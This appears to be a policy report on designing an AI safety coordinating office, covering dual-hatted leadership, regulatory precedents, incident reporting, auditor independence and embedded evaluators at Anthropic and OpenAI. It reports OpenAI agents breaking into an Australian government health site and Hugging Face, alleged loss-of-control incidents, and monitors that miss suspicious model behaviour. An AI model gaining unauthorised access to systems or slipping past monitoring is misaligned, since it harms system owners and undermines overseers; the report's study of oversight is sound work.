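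Clayton became Director of National Intelligence (DNI) on 3 August 2026, and Trump put him in charge of SIF two months later. Congress created the DNI's post in 2004 because it thought one person shouldn't both run an intelligence agency and coordinate the others. Holding both jobs doesn't break the 2004 law, because SIF isn't an intelligence agency. But the 9/11 Commission's practical worry still applies, because a DNI facing a war or a spy scandal will have little time for AI companies.

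In return, Clayton brings the access to secrets that he has as DNI. In June Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* explains that the NSA runs classified tests under the order to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA is one of the agencies Clayton leads, so he is well placed to learn how the models did. He may also learn what foreign governments are trying to steal from developers.

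Much of this would be hard to use in his other job. Suppose an NSA test shows that one company's unreleased model can break into a common type of industrial controller. Clayton could tell that company, or at least its employees who have security clearances. But at a meeting of all the Accord's signatories, he could only ask everyone to strengthen their controls. The other five companies would have to decide whether to spend money on this without being told why.

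Ferguson's two posts are more closely related, which makes holding both more awkward. The FTC is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies broke federal laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and will probably look at harm from rogue AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The investigation started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Ferguson attended the White House meeting on 29 September where OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Accord. The FTC has since subpoenaed both companies for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and reportedly plans to seek testimony from their top executives (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

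One SIF vice chair is building a system for developers to report their failures, and another leads the agency investigating them over such failures. A developer's lawyers will ask whether a warning to Michael's committee could end up in Ferguson's case file. If it could, or if nobody knows, they will advise their client to say as little as possible. SIF could reassure them with a written rule on which reports investigators may see, and for what purposes.

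There is still a good argument for having Ferguson there. SIF can't punish anyone, but the FTC can take a company to court. The FTC also enforces antitrust law, and Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits to development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Developers that want to coordinate would need to persuade him anyway.

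When the leaders' duties conflict, Trump decides, possibly through Wiles. He can settle conflicts quickly because he appointed all four SIF leaders and, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, can dismiss even the FTC's chairman at will. But he has promised not to stifle the industry, and he could settle a conflict between promoting AI companies and investigating them without disclosing it outside the White House.

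### What an office over private companies could copy

The American designs work as well as they do partly because the president can settle disputes. Google and OpenAI have no common superior. If they set up an office whose head has a second job, their contract has to name someone to settle conflicts between the two jobs. The independent majority on the office's board could do this, and an arbitrator could handle disputes over what the contract means. The second employer would also have to promise in writing not to give the head instructions about the office's work.

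The EU's practice of attaching separate rules to each job would be easy to copy. Each decision, letter and request for records should state which post the head is acting in. This would take almost no effort and might have prevented the confusion over Tenet's memo. Losing one post also shouldn't automatically mean losing the other, because that would let whoever controls the outside job remove the head of the office.

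Congress's conditions for splitting the NSA and Cyber Command are useful as a list but have the wrong default. The joint post continues until two senior officials agree that ending it is safe, and in ten years no pair has done so. In an office over private companies, the second post should end on a fixed date, perhaps after two years, unless the independent directors publish reasons for an extension. The contract could list what the office has to acquire by then:

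- technical staff who can run dangerous-capability tests without borrowed experts;
- secure computers of its own;
- signed agreements that give it records directly from each member;
- a deputy who could take over.

The FSB's division of labour would probably suit such an office best. A well-connected person with another job would chair the board and call meetings, while a full-time executive with no other employer would handle records, findings and recommendations to halt a model. The office would keep most of the benefit of the chair's contacts, and nobody with divided loyalties would need to read a developer's secrets. This works only if the chair can't unilaterally hire or dismiss the executive.

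SIF's way of getting results is much harder to copy, because its leaders can pass a problem to an agency that has legal powers, whereas a private executive can only ask one for help. If the founders want someone with government experience, it would be better to hire a former official than a serving one, and to get test results through an agreement with a public testing institute. A serving official, such as the institute's head, would already know how the leading models had performed, but developers gave those results to a government for a particular purpose, and the official would need their consent to use them in the private office. A president or minister could also pressure the office by threatening the official's government job, and developers from other countries would notice this at once.

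### If the head also works for a member

The closest precedent is the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran one of the agencies he was supposed to coordinate. Other agencies could suspect him of favouring the CIA, but they all served the same president and, unlike AI developers, didn't compete for customers.

Suppose the head of safety at one of the three companies behind the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) becomes SAFA's part-time chief executive. On Tuesday she reads in a rival's confidential report that its next model failed a biological-weapons test and will be six weeks late. On Wednesday her own company asks her whether it has time for another month of testing before it releases a competing model, and she now knows that it does. As a senior officer she has a duty of loyalty to her company and would normally tell it anything so important, but she must keep what she learns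 at SAFA confidential. Her company could agree in writing not to expect such information from her, but she would still know it. Even if her advice is honest, the rival can't verify that.

Asking her to step aside from conflicted decisions wouldn't help much. SAFA would have three members, so every decision about a member would concern either her employer or one of its main competitors. If she recommended halting a rival's model, her employer would gain sales. If she cleared it, the rival could accuse her of avoiding a precedent that might later count against her employer. She could safely decide only routine matters, such as leases and salaries. Stepping aside is more practical in a body with hundreds of members, because most cases wouldn't affect her employer. Even so, FINRA, which has thousands of member firms, has a full-time chief executive, although serving industry executives sit on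 its board.

Pay in company shares worsens a dual-hatted official's conflict of interest. If she owned $10 million of her employer's shares, and her recommendation to delay a rival's model by three months raised their price by 5%, she would gain $500,000.

Having a member company employ the head of the office would also undermine her protections against unfair dismissal. The office could give her a five-year term and strict grounds for removal, but the company could still deny her a promotion or fire her from her main job, which would give it more influence over her than the board has. The other members would respond by sending her as little information as the contract allows, so she would know one developer very well and the rest poorly.

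Employees of members can still be useful in less powerful roles. Engineers on loan could help write a testing standard, as long as they don't read rivals' reports or judge whether a company has complied. If the founders are in a hurry, one of their own people could spend up to six months setting up the office by renting the premises, drafting procedures and helping recruit staff. That person should leave before the first confidential report arrives.

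## What happens when one office serves two mandates

An official with two posts can neglect one without being biased or dishonest, simply because an extra hour in the other brings more pay, praise or chance of promotion.

### Ten units of effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who gives a worker several tasks and can measure some of them better than others. The worker has limited attention, so spending time on one task makes it harder to find time for the others. The worker therefore shifts effort to whichever task pays more for an extra unit of effort.

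Suppose an official has ten units of effort a week to divide between a home post and a coordinating post. Each unit brings the official a reward of 3 in the home post and 1 in the coordinating post, where the reward includes everything the official cares about, such as money, a bigger budget or a minister's thanks. The official gives up 2 for every unit spent on coordination, and so spends all ten on the home post.

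| Arrangement | Units for the home post | Units for coordination | Official's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home post earns 3, coordination earns 1 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Coordination raised to 3 | Any split | Any split | 30 |
| Home post cut to 1 | Any split | Any split | 10 |
| Rewards of 3 and 1, with at least four units reserved for coordination | 6 | 4 | 22 |

When the rewards are equal, the official doesn't mind how the week is divided and will follow an instruction to spend, say, five units on each post.

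The all-or-nothing result depends on every unit spent on a task earning the same reward. More realistically, the tenth hour on a task achieves less than the first. Suppose an extra unit earns 3 divided by the units already spent in the home post, or 1 divided by the units already spent on coordination. The official then spends 7.5 units on the home post and 2.5 on coordination, because at that split one more unit would earn 0.4 in either. If the two roles were rewarded equally, the official would divide the time evenly. Reserving four units for coordination still increases the time spent on it, but reserving two changes nothing, because the official already spends 2.5.

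To raise the reward for coordination, someone has to measure it, and disasters that didn't happen are hard to count. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of teachers who may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking when their pay depends on test scores. They show that if an important task can't be measured, it can be best to pay a fixed wage, even when another task is easy to measure. This is hard to apply to a head who holds two posts, because a president or another employer, not the coordinating body, sets the rewards in the home post.

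A minimum reserved for coordination is easier to arrange, but it gives the head of the office a reason to cheat, since every unit taken back from coordination earns 2 more. The office can check whether the head attended a meeting more easily than whether the head had read the papers.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should restrict outside activities most when performance in the main job is hard to measure and reward. This is a good argument against letting a coordinating executive have a second job at all. But the argument is weaker if the second job makes coordination easier, for example because the executive already knows from it which models are dangerous.

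### Promoting an industry and policing it

Governments have often told one agency both to promote an industry and to police it. These jobs compete for attention, and they can conflict directly, because a strict safety rule may slow the growth the agency is supposed to encourage.

Under a 1954 law, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. In the 1960s, critics complained that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. President Gerald Ford signed a law splitting the AEC on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate energy research agency started work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). According to the NRC, both supporters and critics of nuclear power had come to want separate agencies for promotion and regulation. The energy crisis was another reason,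 since the government wanted one agency to coordinate research on all kinds of energy.

Four years later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found signs that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, where many of the staff had come from the AEC.

The U.S. Congress changed the aviation regulator's duties without splitting the agency. FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* explains that a 1958 law had required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to develop air commerce as well as regulate its safety. Critics criticized this combination after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board. That October, Congress passed a law with a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate".

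The change was smaller than the heading suggests. Congress inserted "safety of" before "air commerce" in the title of the section on promotion but kept the promotion of civil aeronautics, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, has pointed out that lawmakers attached a note saying they didn't intend to change how the FAA worked. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee again found that the FAA had supervised Boeing far too weakly. Changing the wording of an agency's mandate probably does little if its staff, its budget and the politicians in charge stay the same.

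The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased stretches of seabed to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling, and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. About a month later, the Interior Department announced that it would break up the MMS, and by October 2011 a separate body did each of these three jobs.

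Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, blames the disaster on the 1982 decision to combine revenue collection and safety oversight in one agency, the Minerals Management Service. He points out that the agency issued drilling permits in violation of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions, and let companies draft rules that suited them.

Christopher Carrigan, a professor of public policy, doubts that revenue collection was the problem. Before the spill, the department's inspector general reported that MMS employees had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry. But Carrigan argued that this happened largely in the revenue unit, which worked in a different place from the safety regulators and had little to do with them (*Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, The Regulatory Review,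 2011).

Leasing and safety were much closer. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, accepts that this made it possible for safety to lose out, but thinks political pressure and public demand for oil did more damage than the agency's structure. *Why Agencies Fail*, a post on a Middlebury College blog, likewise argues that the MMS was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up permits. If so, a separate safety regulator answering to the same politicians would have faced much the same pressure. The government had also already tried splitting the offshore work between two agencies, but they coordinated it badly, so the interior secretary merged it into one in 1982.

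### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Famous disasters can't show whether agencies with two mandates usually do worse, because agencies that work well get little attention. Carrigan's dissertation therefore compared 144 US federal agencies, which ran 1,062 programmes in total. It became a 2017 book with the same title, which covers the same number of agencies and programmes, according to a review published by the Cato Institute.

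From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office rated nearly every federal programme, partly on whether it achieved its goals. Carrigan averaged the scores on that measure for each agency, giving more weight to better-funded programmes. He counted an agency as mixed if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
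|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Mixed | 38 | 47.9 |

Mixed agencies scored about 9 points lower than the other agencies as a group. If the two groups performed equally well, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for funding and political leaning, and about the same when he compared agencies within the same department.

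Mixed agencies did about equally badly at both jobs, averaging 49.0 for regulation and 48.2 for everything else. This contradicts the common belief that such agencies sacrifice regulation. It also doesn't fit a simple reading of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which agencies should do well at the better-rewarded task. Some agencies could still have neglected regulation while others neglected their remaining work, because these differences could cancel out in the averages.

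Another explanation is that people with several goals don't know which one matters. In government surveys, 29% of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. Carrigan found that this confusion explained only part of the performance gap. He later found, in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), that agencies with more programmes also perform worse, so some mixed agencies may have too much to do.

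Only 11 agencies in the study did nothing but regulate, and the ratings came from George W. Bush's budget office, which gave noticeably higher scores to conservative agencies. More importantly, governments may combine jobs because they are hard to do apart, and those jobs might score badly under any structure. The 9-point gap is therefore not an estimate of how much a mixed agency would gain from being split.

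Christopher Carrigan doubts that splitting agencies solves the problem. Two goals can conflict even when the work behind them overlaps. For example, officials who lease seabed for drilling need much of the same information as officials who judge whether drilling there is safe. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), he describes a cycle in which governments break up an agency after a disaster, recombine it after another disaster 20 years later, and then break it up again. Each reorganisation is expensive and replaces one set of problems with another.

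### What a combined post gains

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets interest rates and supervises large banks. After the financial crisis, Congress considered taking supervision away from it. At a House hearing in March 2010, its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, defended keeping the two roles together. As Carrigan recounts, supporters argued that close contact with banks gave the Federal Reserve data for setting interest rates and helped it decide how to lend in an emergency. Opponents replied that it might set rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes as their supervisor.

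Congress left bank supervision where it was and created a vice chairman to give it more weight. But it moved consumer protection, which critics thought the bank regulators had neglected, to a new bureau with its own head. Founders of a coordinating office could likewise identify which tasks need information from the home post and separate the others.

The information a dual-hatted head gets from the other post has to be very useful to make up for the time that post takes. If a dual-hatted head spends four units of effort on coordination and a full-time executive spends ten, the dual-hatted head has to achieve 2.5 times as much with each unit to keep up. That is plausible in the office's first months, when a full-time executive would have no test results and few contacts. It becomes less likely once the office has its own staff and records. A single secret warning about a dangerous model could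 be worth more than months of routine work, but only if the head is allowed to act on it in the coordinating post.

High rank has a similar effect, since a chief executive who would ignore a small private office may return a call from a senior official. The official has to be careful that the call doesn't sound like a threat from the government.

When one person heads both mandates, they can settle a conflict between them quickly, but this is a doubtful advantage because they can do it without anyone else knowing the conflict existed. Two separate heads would probably leave a written record of their argument. An overseer can't ask about a decision it never heard of, so a joint head should have to write a short note whenever the mandates conflict.

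### Testing the remedies

A full-time deputy for each post is probably the most useful remedy, because each deputy then has no other job to turn to. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that only one person should be responsible for each task, and that the tasks hardest to measure should go to one person and the easiest to another. The deputy for coordination could therefore have a fixed salary, while the home employer goes on rewarding its own deputy for results. But a deputy whose career depends on the head will soon learn which post the head cares about, so the office's independent directors should hire the deputy for coordination, and only they should be able to dismiss that person. They also need to fill the job promptly. The Federal Reserve's vice chairmanship for supervision stayed vacant until 2017, seven years after Congress created it.

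Separate budgets stop the head from moving coordination staff to the home post in a busy month. Separate reporting lines are meant to let staff report bad news without going through people who would rather not hear it. In 1961, the US Atomic Energy Commission had its regulatory staff report to the commissioners separately from the staff who ran its other programmes. The same commissioners still made decisions about both, and Congress abolished the agency 13 years later. In a coordinating office, staff should bypass the head and report to the independent directors whenever the two mandates conflict.

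Carrigan emphasises a drawback of both measures. Keeping two staffs apart reduces conflict between their goals but makes it harder for them to share information, and sharing information may be the reason for combining the posts. A sensible arrangement would separate the people who judge developers and let the technical staff share methods and equipment.

Recusal, or stepping aside from a conflicted decision, would help little if the body's head also worked for a member, or if the body's mandates conflicted. The head of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) couldn't have stepped aside from every decision in which faster drilling might have been less safe. Recusal also wouldn't stop the head from neglecting the body's work for their job at the member, because each case they gave up would leave more time for that job.

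If the second post ends on a fixed date unless the independent directors extend it, they have to judge the arrangement before a disaster forces them to. The Interior Department decided to break up the MMS while oil was still flowing into the Gulf and before the main investigations had finished. A date alone isn't enough, though, since the head will always be able to describe some benefit of having two posts. The directors need a record of:

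- how many days a month the head spent on coordination;
- how long urgent requests waited for an answer;
- which decisions changed because of information from the home post;
- how often the head overruled the deputy, and why.

The deputy's staff should keep this record from the first day, because nobody will be able to reconstruct it two years later. If it shows that the head rarely attends and that the useful information could have come through an ordinary agreement with the home institution, the directors can promote the deputy.

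## How the office learns what developers are doing

An office that doesn't get its information through its head's other job has to get it from the developers or from people who have examined them. It can use five channels, which differ mainly in who sees the evidence first.

| Channel | What the developer hands over | Who sees it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Safety frameworks, test summaries, incident reports | The public, a regulator or the office, depending on the document | Anything the developer missed or left out |
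| Confidential pooling | Incidents, flaws and near misses | Other members, or only the staff who run the pool | Which company was involved; incidents that nobody submitted |
| External audit | Records and answers that the auditor asks for | The auditor, then the company's board | Matters outside the audit's scope; often the whole report |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, unreleased models, conversations with staff | The evaluators; the public gets an edited report | Redacted evidence; systems and people that are off limits |
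| Government testing | Early access to a model | Government testers, some with security clearances | Classified results; models that the developer never submits |

### Self-reporting and the Medicare break-in

Self-reporting takes the office almost no work, because developers already write much of the material for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary that the EU's code of practice calls for. Developers also answer questionnaires, such as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) and the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which both include OpenAI's description of how outsiders test its models. Standard questions make companies easier to compare, but OpenAI wrote its own answers and chose its own examples.

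A developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. On 10 November the government released the recommendations of a cross-agency review. It called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to Piper Alderman.

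The government learned of the intrusion 72 to 101 days after it happened, depending on the exact days in June and August. OpenAI knew about it for 10 to 40 of those days. If OpenAI had reported the intrusion within 72 hours of discovering it, the government would have found out one to five weeks sooner. But OpenAI took at least a month to notice the intrusion, and no reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened that delay.

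In the meantime, Australian officials couldn't check what the agent had touched or look for the same weakness elsewhere. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in July, after the Australian intrusion but before OpenAI had discovered it. A warning in June might not have prevented that attack, but it would have given OpenAI a reason to tighten its controls.

The office should ask members when each incident began as well as when they noticed it. A member that regularly takes two months to notice incidents has a monitoring problem, even if it then reports them within a day.

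Outsiders may also be unaware of most incidents. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation, and OpenAI may count differently, but an office that relied on the news would have known about only a few of those incidents.

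### Pooling incidents in confidence

Developers can learn from each other's failures if they report them to a shared pool. Suppose six developers use the same software to isolate their test environments, and each independently has a 20% chance of noticing a serious flaw in it this year. Without sharing, each developer has a 20% chance of learning about the flaw, but if they all share what they find, the chance that all six learn about it is about 74%.

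All the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement to share such information in March 2025. It covers three kinds:

- vulnerabilities and other flaws that attackers could exploit;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or misuse them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The information generally goes only to the FMF's members, so regulators and the public can't easily tell how much the members share or whether a company withholds its most embarrassing cases.

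Aviation has the best-known record of this kind of cooperation. The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in the late 1990s, brings together airlines, aircraft makers, unions and the government. It studies what causes accidents, chooses safety measures and tracks whether its members adopt them. It set out to cut the risk of death in US commercial aviation by 80% within ten years, and between 1998 and 2008 the risk fell by 83%.

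The team can't take credit for all of that. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) credits the team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, and there was no group of similar American airlines outside the effort for comparison. Some of the team's measures might have been adopted anyway. For instance, it promoted systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, but the FAA was already moving to require these after a 1995 crash in Colombia.

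The fall in risk is also weak evidence of how many accidents a pool of near-miss data prevents. In its first decade, the team worked mainly from the records of past accidents. The programme that combines airlines' flight data and confidential staff reports on a large scale began only in 2007, after most of the improvement had happened. Aviation is still good evidence that competitors can cooperate on safety for decades.

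Someone also has to act on the data. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing safety records from roughly the previous three years and found 15,214 times when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other while less than 400 feet apart in altitude. A coordinating office should make a named employee responsible for looking for such patterns and set a deadline for answering each serious warning.

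Airlines share data partly because an independent non-profit, MITRE, holds it and removes names before others see the results. Removing names would work less well for AI because, with only six members, a description of what a model did would often identify its developer. The office could keep the full reports private and send members only the technical lesson, such as which software to fix. It would also need a promise about how others may use the reports.

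Australia hasn't yet decided whether to make such a promise. On 12 October a parliamentary committee recommended expanding "limited use protections", which restrict how authorities can use a company's voluntary disclosure against it in enforcement. The Medicare review recommended exploring similar protections for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities, and the government accepted this. But Piper Alderman noted that the government's plan for regulating frontier developers didn't mention them. Even if a private office promises not to pass a report on voluntarily, a court or regulator can still demand a copy.

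The protection should cover only the report, so that a regulator can still punish a company for what the regulator finds out independently. It also shouldn't cover deliberate violations. American aviation programmes generally spare pilots who report honest mistakes but exclude crimes and intentional falsification.

### The Accord's audits

The White House Accord is a one-page document that asks each company for four layers of control:

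1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and after release. They should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls and the monitoring.
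4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and makes sure that the company deals with what they reveal.

On 3 December, members of the government's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates for some of this, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team and hired an external auditor |
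| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for controls that monitor alignment in critical areas, including unexpected access to computer systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance; companies only "aim" to meet this date |

The order of the deadlines is a little awkward. Companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor could end up helping to write the standards it will later check. The board committees also have to review compliance by the day the standards are due, when few auditors will have had time to test anything.

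According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Accord doesn't define auditor independence, set qualifications for auditors or specify what they must test. Companies make those decisions themselves, and they don't have to publish the audit reports or send them to the government. A coordinating office would therefore get nothing from these audits by default. The office's contract with members should entitle it to the full report at the same time as the board committee receives it, along with a list of anything the auditor asked for and didn't get.

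### Who should choose and pay the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the company. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured the effect of this incentive in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one group, nothing changed. For the 233 factories in the other, they changed several things at once:

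- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain as ordinary error. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

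The changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The results also depended on a regulator that could punish the worst polluters. Engineers can check a smoke reading by taking a second one, but two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive.

Even so, an office could copy most of the design. Members would pay into a common fund, and the office would draw each member's auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms, leaving out any with a conflict of interest. A second firm would repeat a random tenth of the tests. The main obstacle is that few organisations can audit a frontier developer, so removing those with conflicts might leave only one or two to choose from. Fixed terms and payment from the common fund would still help, because the developer couldn't reward a friendly auditor with another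 contract.

SB 813, a 2025 California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, originally proposed that the attorney general approve private verifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. A verifier would have to explain how it would test and monitor AI systems, and could then certify those that met its standards. If a certified system later injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a verifier that did its job badly or lost its independence.

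This gives developers a reason to seek scrutiny without making it compulsory. But if they can choose between several verifiers, a lenient one will attract more customers, and the attorney general may not find out that it is lenient until a certified model has hurt someone. The defence would then make it harder for the victims to win compensation.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors register with the state, which would publish a list of them and let people report misconduct. It also proposed limits on auditors' financial ties to the companies they audit and on taking jobs with them afterwards. An office that draws auditors by lot could get much of its list from such a register. Under both bills, though, the company would still choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

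### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Earlier outside assessors mostly tested models to confirm or add to a developer's safety claims, as in the programme OpenAI described in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). An embedded evaluator can also watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make them.

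Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his September essay, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. Both companies have since let evaluators in. Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced anything similar, although the Accord, which they signed, requires them to hire external auditors.

Anthropic's most extensive arrangement is with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms of that arrangement and of Anthropic's arrangement with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR and three other research organisations. Two of those three published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing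 an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and developer | Staff or duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Offices, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
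| SecureBio at Anthropic | Early stage | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including their written reasoning; selected safety tests and transcripts | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

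METR's rights at Anthropic have grown quickly. METR said at the time of a pilot review in 2025 that it had received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal version of a later report when they assessed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto the whole review, though it made no redactions.

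In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. So at least once, an evaluator with extensive access has publicly questioned a developer's judgement on an important point.

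The terms at OpenAI are narrower. Transluce said its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

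Apollo's rules on conversations with staff limit what it can learn and publish. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system misses half of the suspicious behaviour it should catch. If OpenAI hasn't approved the engineer for such conversations, Apollo has to involve the company before the two can discuss the claim in depth. Apollo can then publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. These rules prevent rumours from being published as findings, but an engineer who fears for their job will probably keep quiet.

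Transluce is barred from publishing its results about internal-only models, which is a more serious gap. Developers use these models before anyone outside has seen them, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, and a coordinating office should ask for them too.

METR's work at OpenAI will concentrate on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself called this less extensive than what METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

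Even with good access, a small team can get more material than it can analyze. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Six people working for four months can do better, but they still can't read everything a large developer's agents produce.

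Another problem is evaluators' financial independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. But Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation.

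Transluce takes no payment for its work at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work.

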